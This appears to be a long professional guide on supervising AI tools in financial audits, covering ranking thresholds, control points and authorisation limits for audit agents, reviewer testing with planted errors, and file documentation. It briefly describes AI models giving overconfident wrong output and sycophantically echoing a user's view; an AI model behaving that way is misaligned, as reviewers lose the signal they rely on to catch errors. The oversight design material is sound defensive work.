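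Some ways of choosing the 60 are better than drawing them at random, provided the team doesn't then treat them as representative. Reading every unselected entry above a set amount limits how large any single remaining miss can be. Reading the entries just below the threshold helps show whether the cut-off is sensible, though it won't reveal a kind of entry that the tool ranks far lower. On a public test ledger of 102,429 synthetic entries with eight kinds of anomaly, Gronewald and colleagues found that the method with the most hits in its first 1,000 entries didn't reach one of the kinds until rank 4,641. Reading a few hundred entries past the first 1,000 would not have found that kind. Two simpler methods found few anomalies overall but reached all eight kinds within 1,386 entries. Running a different method over the whole ledger and reading the entries that only it flags may therefore be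 a better use of time than reading further down the same ranking.

### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold raises recall if the missed items scored just below it. Suppose the firm lets the tool select 600 journal entries instead of 300, and the extra 300 include one of the two missed entries. Reviewing the extra entries at 15 minutes each takes the team 75 hours. The other missed entry may be at rank 9,000, too low for any workable threshold to reach.

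Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, measured a similar trade-off on the invented ledger of a garden tools trader, with 51,076 transactions and 573 planted anomalies. Four fixed rules flagged all 573, along with 10,019 normal transactions. Keeping only the transactions that the best-performing AI model also flagged cut the false alarms to 1,214 but missed 19 anomalies. Feeding the rules' results into the model as extra input recovered all 19 but added 667 false alarms, or about 35 for each anomaly recovered. The researchers changed the method rather than the threshold, but the auditor faces the same choice between reading more and missing more. The rules' perfect score means little, because the researchers had planted anomalies only among transactions that the rules already flagged. The researchers also knew there were 573 anomalies to find,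 whereas an audit team knows how many extra journals it has read but not how many problems remain.

A long list also creates more work in some countries than in others. Auditors of US public companies must investigate the items that a technology-assisted test of details identifies, whereas IAASB guidance from 2023, according to Gronewald and colleagues, allows auditors to follow up only a selection of the items that automated tools flag. US teams therefore have a reason unrelated to risk to prefer a high threshold. Fixing the threshold before anyone sees how long the list is, and requiring central approval to raise it, would remove most of that temptation.

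The tool can also learn from the team's findings. Gronewald and colleagues tested this with a simulated auditor who reviewed 100 entries in four rounds, with the model learning from the results after each round. On the public ledger, the average number of anomalies found rose from 40 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds of anomaly found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The auditor could label only entries the tool had already ranked near the top, so the model mostly got better at finding the kinds of anomaly it was already finding.

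### What an agent decides along the way

The contract tool performs several steps by itself, but people designed the whole sequence, and almost the only choice the model makes about how to proceed is whether to ask for help. Other agents have more freedom. For example, an auditor might ask an agent to find liabilities that a company left unrecorded at 31 December, and give it the ledger, the January bank payments and a folder of supplier invoices.

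According to the FRC, the orchestrator interprets the goal, plans the work and combines the results, and may also decide when to repeat a step or change course. It can go wrong at each of these tasks. It might interpret "unrecorded liabilities" as "unpaid supplier invoices" and leave out legal claims. It might plan to examine only January payments, which can't reveal a debt that is still unpaid. When combining the results, it might attribute to a component a conclusion that the component never produced.

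A workflow engine, which is ordinary software and not a language model, carries out the plan. It controls which component runs next, what prompt that component receives, which tools it may use and what happens after an error. Designers can therefore fix some of these choices in code even if they leave the plan to the orchestrator.

An agent like this has a ranking problem at every step where it narrows its material, often without a visible threshold. If it reduces 4,000 January payments to 150 worth matching and then reports 14 late invoices, the auditor receives 14 well-documented findings, which may all be correct. But reviewing them won't reveal the debts that the plan excluded at the start, because those debts don't appear in the output.

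### Control points and authorisation

A control point gives the auditor a chance to intervene before that happens. The FRC suggests that a control point might come when certain intermediate output is ready, when the tool is about to perform certain actions, or after a set amount of time or activity. The firm chooses the points by considering where the tool is most likely to go wrong, whether a person could do anything about it there, and how much an undetected error would harm the audit. Certification tests help the firm judge where the tool is likely to go wrong because they show which steps are weak.

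The most valuable time for the auditor to check the liabilities agent's work is probably right after the plan. The auditor reads one page, which includes the goal as the orchestrator has restated it, and can see that legal claims are missing. No later check takes as little effort or prevents as much. A second check belongs after the agent has cut 4,000 payments to 150. The auditor needs to see the criteria it used and how many payments each one excluded, because reviewing only the 150 would lead to the same difficulty as with ranked journals. A third check comes before the agent drafts its conclusion, when the auditor can compare the 14 invoices with the company's known disputes and large suppliers.

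Authorisation concerns actions more than output. The FRC expects designers to consider rules on which actions a system may take, which tools it may use, and when it needs a person's permission, but it doesn't supply a list. A sensible dividing line is that an agent may read, match and calculate inside the audit platform by itself, but needs permission for anything that reaches outside the platform, is hard to undo, or changes what the audit covers:

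- **Contact with others:** emailing the client or a supplier, which may reveal what the auditors are testing.
- **New data:** opening client records that the auditor did not supply for the task.
- **Changes of scope:** dropping a supplier, a subsidiary or a period from the test.
- **Changes to the audit file:** overwriting a working paper or marking a procedure as complete.

Developers should build these limits into the software, because a model may lose or misapply instructions in its prompt during a long task. For example, if the mail component will not run without an auditor's approval, the control doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to ask first. The FRC says more generally that fixed rules complement language models well because the models' behaviour is not fully predictable. Its guidance also covers rules for what the system does when something goes wrong, including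 when to call a person and how to stop safely. If a time limit stops the agent after 30 minutes with 900 payments unread, its output has to state this plainly.

Control points can introduce errors too. An auditor who doesn't understand the task may approve a poor plan or send the agent in a worse direction, and the FRC lists such decisions among the causes of deficient output. Having too many control points can also weaken review, because someone who has approved 40 harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. The firm should reserve control points for decisions the auditor might realistically reject.

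KPMG's trial audit of a FTSE 250 company was largely automated but still involved a lot of human work. Kobie (2026) reports in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* that staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from previous audits, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. Umesh reports that the agents proposed next steps and drafted findings, and that an auditor had to step in once when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Almost any supervisor will deal with a failed match that an agent reports, but it is much harder to supervise an agent that matches the wrong regulation and carries on. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, where a few people will have to watch more of this work. Its UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, told the Financial Times that the technology could not yet scale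 to thousands of audits.

### Errors that the tool does not flag

The contract tool has a different kind of control point, which the FRC calls dynamic. Its prompts instruct the model to refer a clause to the auditor when it is not certain enough whether to extract the clause or how to evaluate it, so there are no fixed stops. This uses auditors' time efficiently because they spend it on the hard cases, which they decide using criteria from the firm. Schindler (2026), in *The most useful question about AI in audit*, even argues that a firm can defend its audit only if it knows when to return a question to a person.

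The weakness is that the model's output determines when a question goes to the auditor. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI can be confident without being correct, so all its output looks excellent and reviewers can't tell which parts need scrutiny. The FRC lists overconfidence among the known faults that certification may test for, and notes that some models are less prone to it than others. A model that has misread a clause may be just as confident as one that has read it correctly, and then the clause never reaches the auditor.

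Suppose the tool processes 1,000 contracts, misreads 50, and refers 80 to the auditor, including 20 of the misread ones. If the auditor corrects all 20, the other 30 misread contracts remain among the 920 that the tool did not refer, however well the auditor reviews the referrals. The system may still seem to the auditor to work, because a quarter of the referrals exposed a real mistake.

Firms can reduce this risk by adding triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence score. The software can refer a contract to an auditor whenever its value is above a set amount, it has a handwritten amendment, or two models give different results for it.

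The remaining check is to read a random sample of the contracts that the tool handled without human input. Random sampling works far better here than it did with the journals, because misreadings are much more common than the two missed entries were. If the tool misread 30 of the 920 contracts, a sample of 60 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

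## Checking that human reviewers catch errors

Reading a sample of 60 contracts helps only if the auditor notices when the tool has misread a clause. Every other human check also depends on reviewers noticing errors, but a firm's records rarely show whether they can. Physicians missed most of the errors that researchers planted to test them, so a firm shouldn't assume that its own reviewers do much better.

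### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

A reviewer can accept output that is wrong or reject output that is right. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call these mistakes undercorrection and overcorrection, and define a rate for each:

**Undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs**

**Overcorrection = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs**

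Automation bias leads reviewers to correct too little. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, define as giving less weight to a computer's advice than to identical advice from a person. An auditor with this tendency may redo good work or, more seriously, ignore a valid warning.

The auditing standards name automation bias as an obstacle to scepticism, but they don't name the opposite error, which is rejecting sound evidence because software produced it. An auditor who does this still breaches a binding requirement, because ISA 330 requires auditors to consider all relevant evidence, whether it supports or contradicts the accounts. The PCAOB's AS 2810 has a similar rule. The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests training reviewers on automation bias and ways to avoid it, and leaves the method to firms.

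### Experiments with auditors

The best-known experiment is about distrust of AI, and it predates the language models that firms now use. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper by Commerford and colleagues, describes how the researchers asked 170 audit seniors to evaluate a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All the seniors saw the same evidence, but some read that the firm's valuation specialists had produced it and others that its AI system had. The researchers also varied whether the bank's managers had used detailed market data or the judgement of loan officers.

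When managers had used market data, the seniors proposed an average correction of $11.2 million if the evidence came from AI and $19.8 million if it came from people. When managers had relied on judgement, the averages were $19.9 million and $22.1 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seniors therefore discounted the AI's evidence mainly when the client's figures looked objective.

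Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so today's auditors may react differently. The statistical result also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude 29 people who had answered questions about the case wrongly. With those people included, the interaction between the two factors is no longer significant (p = 0.16).

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less sceptical of work by automated tools than of the same work by a colleague. This is compatible with the bank result, although the two look like opposites, because trusting the AI in the bank case meant asking the client for a large correction, whereas trusting a tool that has done the work saves effort. In both experiments, auditors could be less inclined to challenge the accounts when a machine supplied the material.

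Checking less can be a choice rather than a bias. *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an auditor with an AI tool chooses to put in less effort, and the chance of detecting actual fraud stays the same. The model shows how a firm could buy a better tool without detecting more fraud, though it doesn't measure what auditors do.

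Auditors may also be less curious about tests they did not design. In a 2025 experiment by Li, Brazel, Gold and Leiby, 173 audit practitioners read about a data analysis that had turned up a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that 54% of those told they had developed the analysis themselves wanted more work done and took the matter to their boss or the client, compared with 26% of those told they had inherited it. The analysis was not generative AI, and participants responded to a scenario, not a real client. The finding is still a concern because audit teams inherit nearly every tool that their firm certifies centrally.

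More recent work looks at why auditors reject good advice. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, describes two experiments that Peecher, Pietsch, Stirnkorb and Yamoah ran with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before working on an audit case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. Those who wrote about a weakness discounted good AI-supported advice much more. *Coping with changing skill requirements*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, reported that without the confidence-building exercise, auditors thought less of specialists who relied more heavily on AI. Writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers said the reaction was not about the technology itself. Because the advice was good, the experiments don't show whether more confident auditors would also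 accept bad advice more readily.

A tool's reputation can also affect how auditors use it. *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, in Accounting Today, describes an experiment in which the impression that a tool was sophisticated biased auditors' judgement. Gies Business (2025) reports research by Ulla and Commerford in which users' reliance on a firm's AI was influenced by how adaptable the firm said it was. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practising auditors responded to red flags with less scepticism when the analytic tool raising them had a high rate of false positives. Lowering a ranking tool's threshold could therefore add risky items to the list but make auditors less attentive to them.

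None of these experiments asked auditors to spot known errors in a working paper written by generative AI, and such tests are hard to find. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments with generative AI, but they plan to measure auditors’ motivation and later judgement, not whether auditors catch errors.

The most relevant large experiment used online workers instead of auditors. Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people tables from company reports and asked them to check greenhouse gas figures that they believed came from AI. The researchers had written the figures and knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and similar slips, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting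 rules. Trained auditors should do better on rules they know, but many of the errors they review for also can't be found just by comparing two numbers.

### Which remedies have worked

| Remedy | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt people to think of counterarguments | Auditors (Peters) | Reduced the loss of scepticism |
| Explain how someone developed the test | Auditors (NC State) | Follow-up of the red flag was 34%, against 26% without an explanation |
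| Have a supervisor warn about missed misstatements | Auditors (Accounting Today) | Removed the effect of a tool's apparent sophistication |
| Have auditors write about their strengths | Auditors (Moone) | Less discounting of good advice |
| Offer a bonus for accuracy | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | No meaningful effect |
| Require the right figure when rejecting a wrong one | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | Fewer corrections and more accepted errors, but also fewer wrongful rejections |
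| Show three wrong outputs at the start | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | No meaningful effect on later checks |

The table leaves out forming a view before reading the AI's answer because there seems to be no direct test of this on auditors reviewing generative AI. Peters's counterargument exercise comes fairly close. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, also cite a 2011 experiment by Seow in which novices who had to explore for themselves found more control weaknesses than those relying on a system. The auditor should keep the view out of the prompt. AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) warns that AI is prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, so a tool given the auditor's view may simply repeat it.

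Explanations have helped less than firms might hope. In the fraud experiment, a memo on how the analysis was developed led about five more people out of nearly 60 to follow up the red flag, assuming the three groups were the same size. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite earlier research in which experts were unlikely to look at the explanations built into a system. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was right.

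Pressure to be accurate had mixed results, as the supervisor's warning worked but the bonus didn't. However, the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth of participants, while an auditor has far more to lose. The rule that people had to supply the right figure is more instructive, because many firms have a similar one. If a reviewer must write a paragraph to reject a draft but can approve it with one click, the firm could make the effort comparable, for instance by having the reviewer record which source pages they read before approving.

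Firms most readily use training as a remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Seeing the tool fail three times made no difference to the online workers, although that was experience rather than instruction. Good training would also have to cover accounting, because the workers most often missed errors that required knowledge of the rules.

The evidence on review time is inconclusive. Across all participants, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were. In a model that allowed for other differences, slower people were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign people to work quickly or slowly, so these results can't show what would happen if a firm gave its reviewers more time. However, Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which tight time limits made people stick more closely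 to the AI's first suggestion.

### Four measures a firm can collect

**Planted errors.** The central team can put known errors into AI drafts in training files and count how many of them reviewers find. It should not do this on a live audit, where a forgotten error could reach the accounts. The FRC's five kinds of deficient output are a good checklist for making sure a test covers omissions and faulty reasoning as well as invented figures. The files also need correct passages, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

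*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar test from another field, in which eight people reviewed an AI-written research paper with 36 inserted errors. Four of them had help from an AI agent, and both groups were given the same errors. An audit firm could compare two methods of review this way, though with more than four people in each group.

Planted errors can give a misleading measure of how well reviewers catch real errors if they are easier or harder to spot. The person who plants them tends to choose errors that are simple to describe and score, such as a changed date. The test can also become less reliable as staff tell one another what is in it.

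**Correction and rejection rates** come from live audits and take little effort to collect, but they depend on both the tool's performance and the reviewers'. If reviewers correct 20 of 1,000 statements, they may have caught 80% of 25 errors or 40% of 50. A falling correction rate could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Firms should also count changes of fact separately from changes of style, because a reviewer can rewrite every sentence in a memo without checking any of its facts.

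A very short review time can show that a document was not properly checked, as when someone approves a 90-page lease in 20 seconds. Otherwise, review time is weak evidence of quality. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. A long review time may mean careful reading or a phone call with the file open, and staff who know that the firm monitors review time can leave a document on the screen to make their reviews look longer.

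**A second review.** A second person can check the same draft without seeing the first reviewer's notes. The overlap gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests that the second finds about half of all errors. The estimated total is therefore

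**20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

Together, the two reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to find, but people tend to miss the same difficult errors. If the draft also contained 20 errors that neither reviewer had the knowledge to recognise, the estimate would still be about five, but about 25 would remain.

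Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can also overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestion. The second reviewer should therefore begin with the source documents and, for technical subjects, should have different expertise from the first.

### Finding 26 of 40 planted errors

Suppose five reviewers each check a set of drafts with eight planted errors and together find 26 of the 40. The catch rate is

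**26 ÷ 40 = 65%**

and undercorrection is 35%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence range of about 48% to 79%. The test is therefore strong evidence against a claim that these reviewers catch 90% of errors like these, but it can't settle whether they catch half or three-quarters. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 350 planted errors.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats the 40 results as independent when each reviewer supplied eight of them. For example, two reviewers might each have found all eight of their errors, while the other three together found 10 of their 24 (42%). The average would then describe neither group. A test of five people is also weak evidence of how 500 would perform.

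The mix of errors matters as much. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors were invented or altered facts, of which the reviewers found 18 (90%), and the other 20 were omissions, of which they found 8 (40%). The same reviewers would catch about 50% of the tool's real errors if four-fifths of those were omissions, but about 80% if four-fifths were invented or altered facts. The firm needs the tool's certification results to know which mix is realistic.

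Now suppose the firm trains the reviewers and repeats the test with new errors, and they catch 30 out of 40. The catch rate has risen by 10 percentage points, but the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 30. The training may have worked, but the firm can't confirm it from this test.

These figures come from a training exercise and don't give the catch rate in live audits. Reviewers in the exercise expect errors and have no deadline, which probably makes them more careful. They also don't know the fictional client, so they lack background knowledge that might make them suspicious of a number. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the test doesn't show which is larger. It also doesn't show how many errors live drafts contain, which a firm needs to know to judge the remaining risk from a catch rate.

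A firm can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch in real work by having experienced auditors recheck a random sample of completed reviews from the source documents. If the first reviewers had corrected 13 errors and the recheck found another 7, their apparent catch rate would be 13 out of 20, or 65%. The true rate is probably lower because the second group will have missed some errors too.

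### Whether junior auditors lose the skill

Today's reviewers mostly learned to audit by preparing working papers themselves. Holmstrom and Peters point out that auditors develop judgement on the job, beginning with early-career tasks that firms are most likely to automate. Trainees who skip those tasks may never develop the judgement that reviewing requires.

Research on earlier software partly supports this worry. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite a study in which people who had done a task with a system could no longer do it when the system was withdrawn. In another, novice auditors felt they had become better at auditing because the software made their tasks easy. Such confidence is dangerous in a reviewer, who may not realise they need help.

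The two researchers also interviewed 14 people, nearly all of them in audit firms. The interviewees thought firms could manage the risk by introducing tools for narrow tasks, keeping their use optional and training junior staff. But half were partners, and people who run a firm may be slow to notice what its junior staff have not learned. Keeping the tools optional is also harder now that large firms plan to put AI into every stage of the audit.

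Other evidence is more favorable to AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* reports an experiment in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. Peters found no sign that using automated tools made auditors less vigilant in later tasks. An author's summary of *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* reports that firms adopting AI added junior and mid-level jobs and improved their audit quality.

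These results don't rule out a slow loss of skill. The fraud experiment measured what novices could do while using the tool, not what they had learned from it. Peters looked at later tasks, but the concern is about years of missed practice. An increase in junior jobs would give firms more people to train, but it wouldn't show whether those people can review a draft.

Each year, a firm could ask its second-year auditors to write a memo from source documents without an AI draft, then test them on a draft with planted errors. If later intakes did worse at both, that would suggest a loss of skill, although differences in recruitment could also explain it. The firm could also have some trainees prepare a share of their working papers by hand, then compare how many errors they catch with the number caught by trainees who always use the tool. If the trainees with manual practice caught more, the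 firm would have a reason to keep paying for work that the software could do faster.

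## Recording human control in the audit file and central records

A firm that has tested its reviewers knows roughly how many errors they catch in training files. But someone who opens one audit a year later needs to know what a particular person did with a particular piece of AI output. The audit file has to record this, because a spoken explanation is not enough.

### The experienced auditor's test

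Under the main test in ISA 230, the binding international standard on documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand three things from the file: the nature, timing and extent of the procedures; their results and the evidence obtained; and the significant matters that arose, with the team's conclusions and significant judgements about them. IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), the Irish edition, defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the standards and relevant law, the client's business environment, and the accounting issues in its industry.

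The definition doesn't mention knowledge of AI. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists as an open question whether this person should have experience of the specific technology. Until the board answers it, the safest course is to write for a good auditor who has never seen the tool.

The file must also identify the items tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it, when and to what extent. Because a tool can't be a team member, "who did the work" means the person who used it. That person's check of an AI draft is part of the work and separate from the manager's later review, so the file needs to show both. It doesn't need a signature on every page, according to the application material in FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), an older edition with the same test.

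For US public companies, PCAOB's *AS 1215* sets a similar test and adds that the file "must clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed". It requires the reviewer's name and the date, but doesn't mention the extent of the review. It is stricter than ISA 230 about conflicting information. If an AI summary raises a doubt about whether a company can stay in business, and the team concludes that the doubt is unfounded, ISA 230 requires the team to record how it resolved the conflict but lets it discard a document that is wrong or out of date, while AS 1215 requires the file to include the conflicting information itself.

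### What the firm holds centrally

ISQM (UK) 1 requires a firm to document how it has addressed the risk of using unsuitable technology. The FRC's June 2025 guidance suggests what that record should contain for AI tools and what belongs in each audit file instead. The guidance isn't binding, and the FRC says it will assess firms only against the standards.

| Central record | What the firm documents | If a supplier built the tool |
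|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, why the firm uses it, and the broad type of technology | The same |
| Conditions of use | The data, transactions, clients and questions that it suits | The same |
| Development | Why the firm built it, how its use meets auditing and ethical standards, where training and test data came from and why the firm may use them, the choice of model, how the firm limits bias, and when it approved and retired each version | The full history may be unavailable, but the firm still records compliance with standards, lawful use of data, supported versions and plans for updates |
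| Testing | Governance of the tool and the main certification steps | Independent assurance may replace some of this |
| Training | Guidance on using the tool, interpreting its output and resisting automation bias | The same, whoever writes it |
| Explainability | How the design lets users understand the tool's behaviour well enough for its purpose | The firm's judgement, based on what it can find out |
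| Government AI principles | How use of the tool follows them, if no other record covers this | Independent assurance may cover some of them |

For explainability, an approximate account of how inputs affect outputs may be enough. The last row refers to five principles that the UK government expects regulators to apply as a matter of policy rather than law: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. In an audit, contestability could mean that staff can challenge and override the tool's output.

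The version history is most useful to someone reading an old file, who can use it to check that the firm had approved the version recorded there at the time. If a tool has no version numbers because the supplier updates it continuously, the FRC expects the firm to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

AS 1215 also allows central records for firm-wide matters such as training and independence, provided the audit file refers to them. It doesn't mention tool approval, but that seems to be the same kind of matter. Firms must keep US audit files for seven years, but the amended QC 1000 requires them to keep quality control documentation for only five, so a firm should keep its version history for as long as it keeps any audit file that refers to it.

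### What goes in the audit file

For an automated tool or technique, the FRC's list for the audit file has four parts:

- **Description:** what the tool does and whether the team used it to assess risk, obtain evidence or both. The team also records the versions of the tool and model, any changes to the settings, and the data or prompts it entered. If the software blocks every version except the latest approved one, the firm can document that control centrally and leave out the version number.
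- **Suitability:** how the audit met the firm's conditions of use, and in particular how the team made sure that the input data were complete and accurate.
- **Approval:** evidence that the central function approved the tool for this audit, unless it has approved the tool for all audits.
- **Use of the output:** how the team used the output to reach a judgement or plan further work.

The firm can keep more of the record centrally for a tool that many teams use, but a tool that one team adapted needs a fuller account in that team's file. IAASB's *Audit Documentation When Using Automated Tools and Techniques* (2020), which isn't binding either, similarly suggests that a team using a tool without formal approval may record why it believes the tool works, the tool is secure and its users are competent.

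The FRC's 2026 examples show that the file record can be short. An auditor who uses a generative tool to focus their reading of board minutes records that use and how the output affected their further work and conclusions. An auditor who uses the contract-scoring tool also records how the audit met the conditions of use, which contracts the tool selected, the risk indicators in each, and the testing that followed.

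Most of the FRC's four-part list is about the tool, and the last part covers how the team used the output, not how anyone checked it. A team could complete the list without mentioning any errors it found. The binding requirement to record the extent and results of the work does cover these checks and errors, so a firm that turns the FRC's list into a form should add a space for what the person checked and changed.

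AS 1215 lets an auditor identify the items inspected by giving their source and the selection criteria, such as all payments over $10,000 in October. Anyone with the ledger can rebuild that list. When an AI tool ranks the items, a description such as "high-risk journals" is not enough to rebuild the ranking, so the file should also hold the list itself, the threshold, and the size of the population it came from.

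### When a drafting aid needs no record

The FRC treats some tools differently because they help the team without performing an audit procedure. Its examples are tools that write first drafts of working papers, tools that look for gaps in finished work, and chatbots that answer questions about the firm's methodology. The file may not need to mention these tools, provided an experienced auditor could understand the significant matters and the basis for the audit report without knowing the team had used them.

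There is a good case for not recording AI help with wording. Auditors don't record their use of a spellchecker or a colleague's suggestion for a clearer sentence, and ISA 230 doesn't require them to keep superseded drafts. The auditor who signs a working paper adopts its wording, and an outsider mainly needs the evidence behind it. If every page carried a notice that AI helped with the text, readers would soon skip it. The FRC also warns that over-documentation takes time away from work that does more for audit quality.

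"Drafting" covers very different activities. A tool that tidies up an auditor's notes adds no facts, but one that reads 30 contracts and drafts the working paper also determines what the paper says the contracts contain, which is close to performing the procedure. Even ordinary software can be hard to classify, and the IAASB has heard from people unsure whether "automated tools and techniques" includes Excel. Busy teams also have a reason to choose whichever label involves less paperwork, and a manager who doesn't know that a model drafted a paragraph has less reason to look for omissions.

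Another objection is that the firm may be unable to trace which audits a faulty tool affected. Suppose a firm discovers that one version of its drafting tool ignored footnotes in scanned documents. If nobody recorded which audits used that version, the firm may have to reopen every audit that could have used it. A central log of who used which version on which audit would solve this without adding anything to the audit files.

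A workable rule would depend on where the facts came from. The file needs no record of the tool if the auditor supplied the facts and the tool only put them into words. If the tool took the facts from the client's documents, the file should identify the tool, whatever the firm calls it. The FRC's position is sound for methodology chatbots and for rewording, but a firm that applied it to every first draft would leave too much out of the file.

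### Output that nobody can reproduce

An audit team can't rely on someone running a language model again to find out what it produced. Unlike a spreadsheet formula, the model may answer the same prompt differently an hour later, and its supplier may have withdrawn it by the time an inspector asks about the output. This doesn't rule out using the output as part of the evidence, because ISA 230 requires the work to be understandable but doesn't require it to be repeatable.

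The standards don't specify exactly what to keep. The IAASB's 2020 paper suggests that auditors don't typically need to keep the tool or the complete original data set, but may keep earlier attempts that help explain the final one. As of November 2025, the board's catalogue still listed several unanswered questions, including whether to keep the input data and each refinement of the settings, and whether to keep the full output or only a description of it.

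Answers will take time. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December and sets out principles instead of rules for particular technologies. The board aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026). In its consultation paper *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the Australian standard-setter, AUASB, expects them to apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, which means 2029 at the earliest.

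Companies face the same problem in their own accounting. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises guidance from COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for internal control. It recommends logging the model and version, prompts, key inputs and outputs, and approvals. The word "key" matters, because a log of everything would be enormous. For an audit firm, reasonable defaults might be:

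| Record | What it adds | Drawback | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Shows what the auditor asked for | May contain client data | For a library prompt, its number and version; otherwise the full text |
| Output before editing | Shows what a person changed | A later reader may mistake it for the finished work | Keep it, clearly labelled, if it supports a conclusion |
| Intermediate steps | Show where an agent discarded material | Mostly routine | Keep the plan, the reasons and counts for exclusions, and people's decisions at control points |
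| Repeated runs | Reveal conflicting answers | Mostly near-duplicates | Keep every run that gave a materially different answer |
| The model's written reasoning | May help a reader follow the output | May misdescribe how the model got there | Keep it only if the auditor relied on it |
| System log | Shows who used the tool, when, and on which files | Bulky and full of client data | Hold it centrally, with limited access and a set deletion date |

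Repeated runs need the most care. The FRC leaves it to the team's judgement whether to document key aspects of each run or only the last. Suppose a loan agreement contains a problem and the tool wrongly reports none one time in five. If the runs are independent, an auditor who tries three times will get at least one clean answer with probability

**1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49**

and, by keeping only that answer, could create a file that looks perfectly orderly. A team can reasonably discard a run that differed only in wording. If a run used the wrong document, a note of the mistake is enough. But an unwelcome answer should stay, with the reason for rejecting it. In the US, discarding it could breach AS 1215 if it concerned a significant issue.

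Keeping everything also has risks. The two lines that matter can be hard to find in a 400-page log, which may include a warning from the model that nobody read or answered. The log also puts copies of the client's contracts, payroll and board papers in another place that the firm has to protect. If the supplier deletes conversations after 30 days, the output may disappear before the team saves it, but if the supplier keeps them for years, client data will stay outside the firm, possibly for longer than the client agreed to.

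The PCAOB cut the time for assembling the final file of a US audit from 45 days to 14, according to the SEC notice on the change. For a report released on 26 February 2027, the deadline is 12 March. After that, nobody may delete anything from the file for seven years, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. The international standards have a similar ban on deletion, but their application material ordinarily allows 60 days for assembly.

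A US firm may have to keep a chatbot conversation even if it leaves it out of the audit file. As AS 1215 notes, a separate SEC rule requires auditors to keep a wider set of records, including emails and other communications. The rule covers records connected with the audit that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. An hour-long exchange in which an auditor uses a chatbot to work through a loan loss estimate might well qualify. Firms need a policy on which conversations to keep before staff start clearing their chat histories.

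### Two model entries and a weak one

The first model entry uses the earlier example of the packaging company whose AI-drafted summary missed a breached loan condition. All names, dates and reference numbers in these entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for a drafted summary |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the £12 million bank loan was a current or long-term liability at 31 December 2025 |
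| Tool | Document summary tool, version 3.2, centrally approved for UK loan agreements. Library prompt L-14, unchanged |
| Input | Loan agreement, four quarterly covenant certificates and three bank letters. P. Shah asked the bank to confirm that the set was complete |
| Checked | Before opening the draft, Shah listed the points it should cover, including a ratio for each quarter. Shah then read every source document and compared all 14 statements in the draft with them |
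| Found | The 14 statements were correct. The draft omitted the September certificate, which shows a ratio of 2.6 against a minimum of 3.0. The tool had failed to read a poor scan. Shah found no other unreadable pages |
| Changed | Shah rejected the draft's conclusion and rewrote the analysis. The unedited draft is at F4.2 |
| Concluded | The loan is current, because the bank did not waive the breach until 19 January 2026. Management has corrected the accounts. See G1 for going concern and B6 for the added fraud risk in December revenue |
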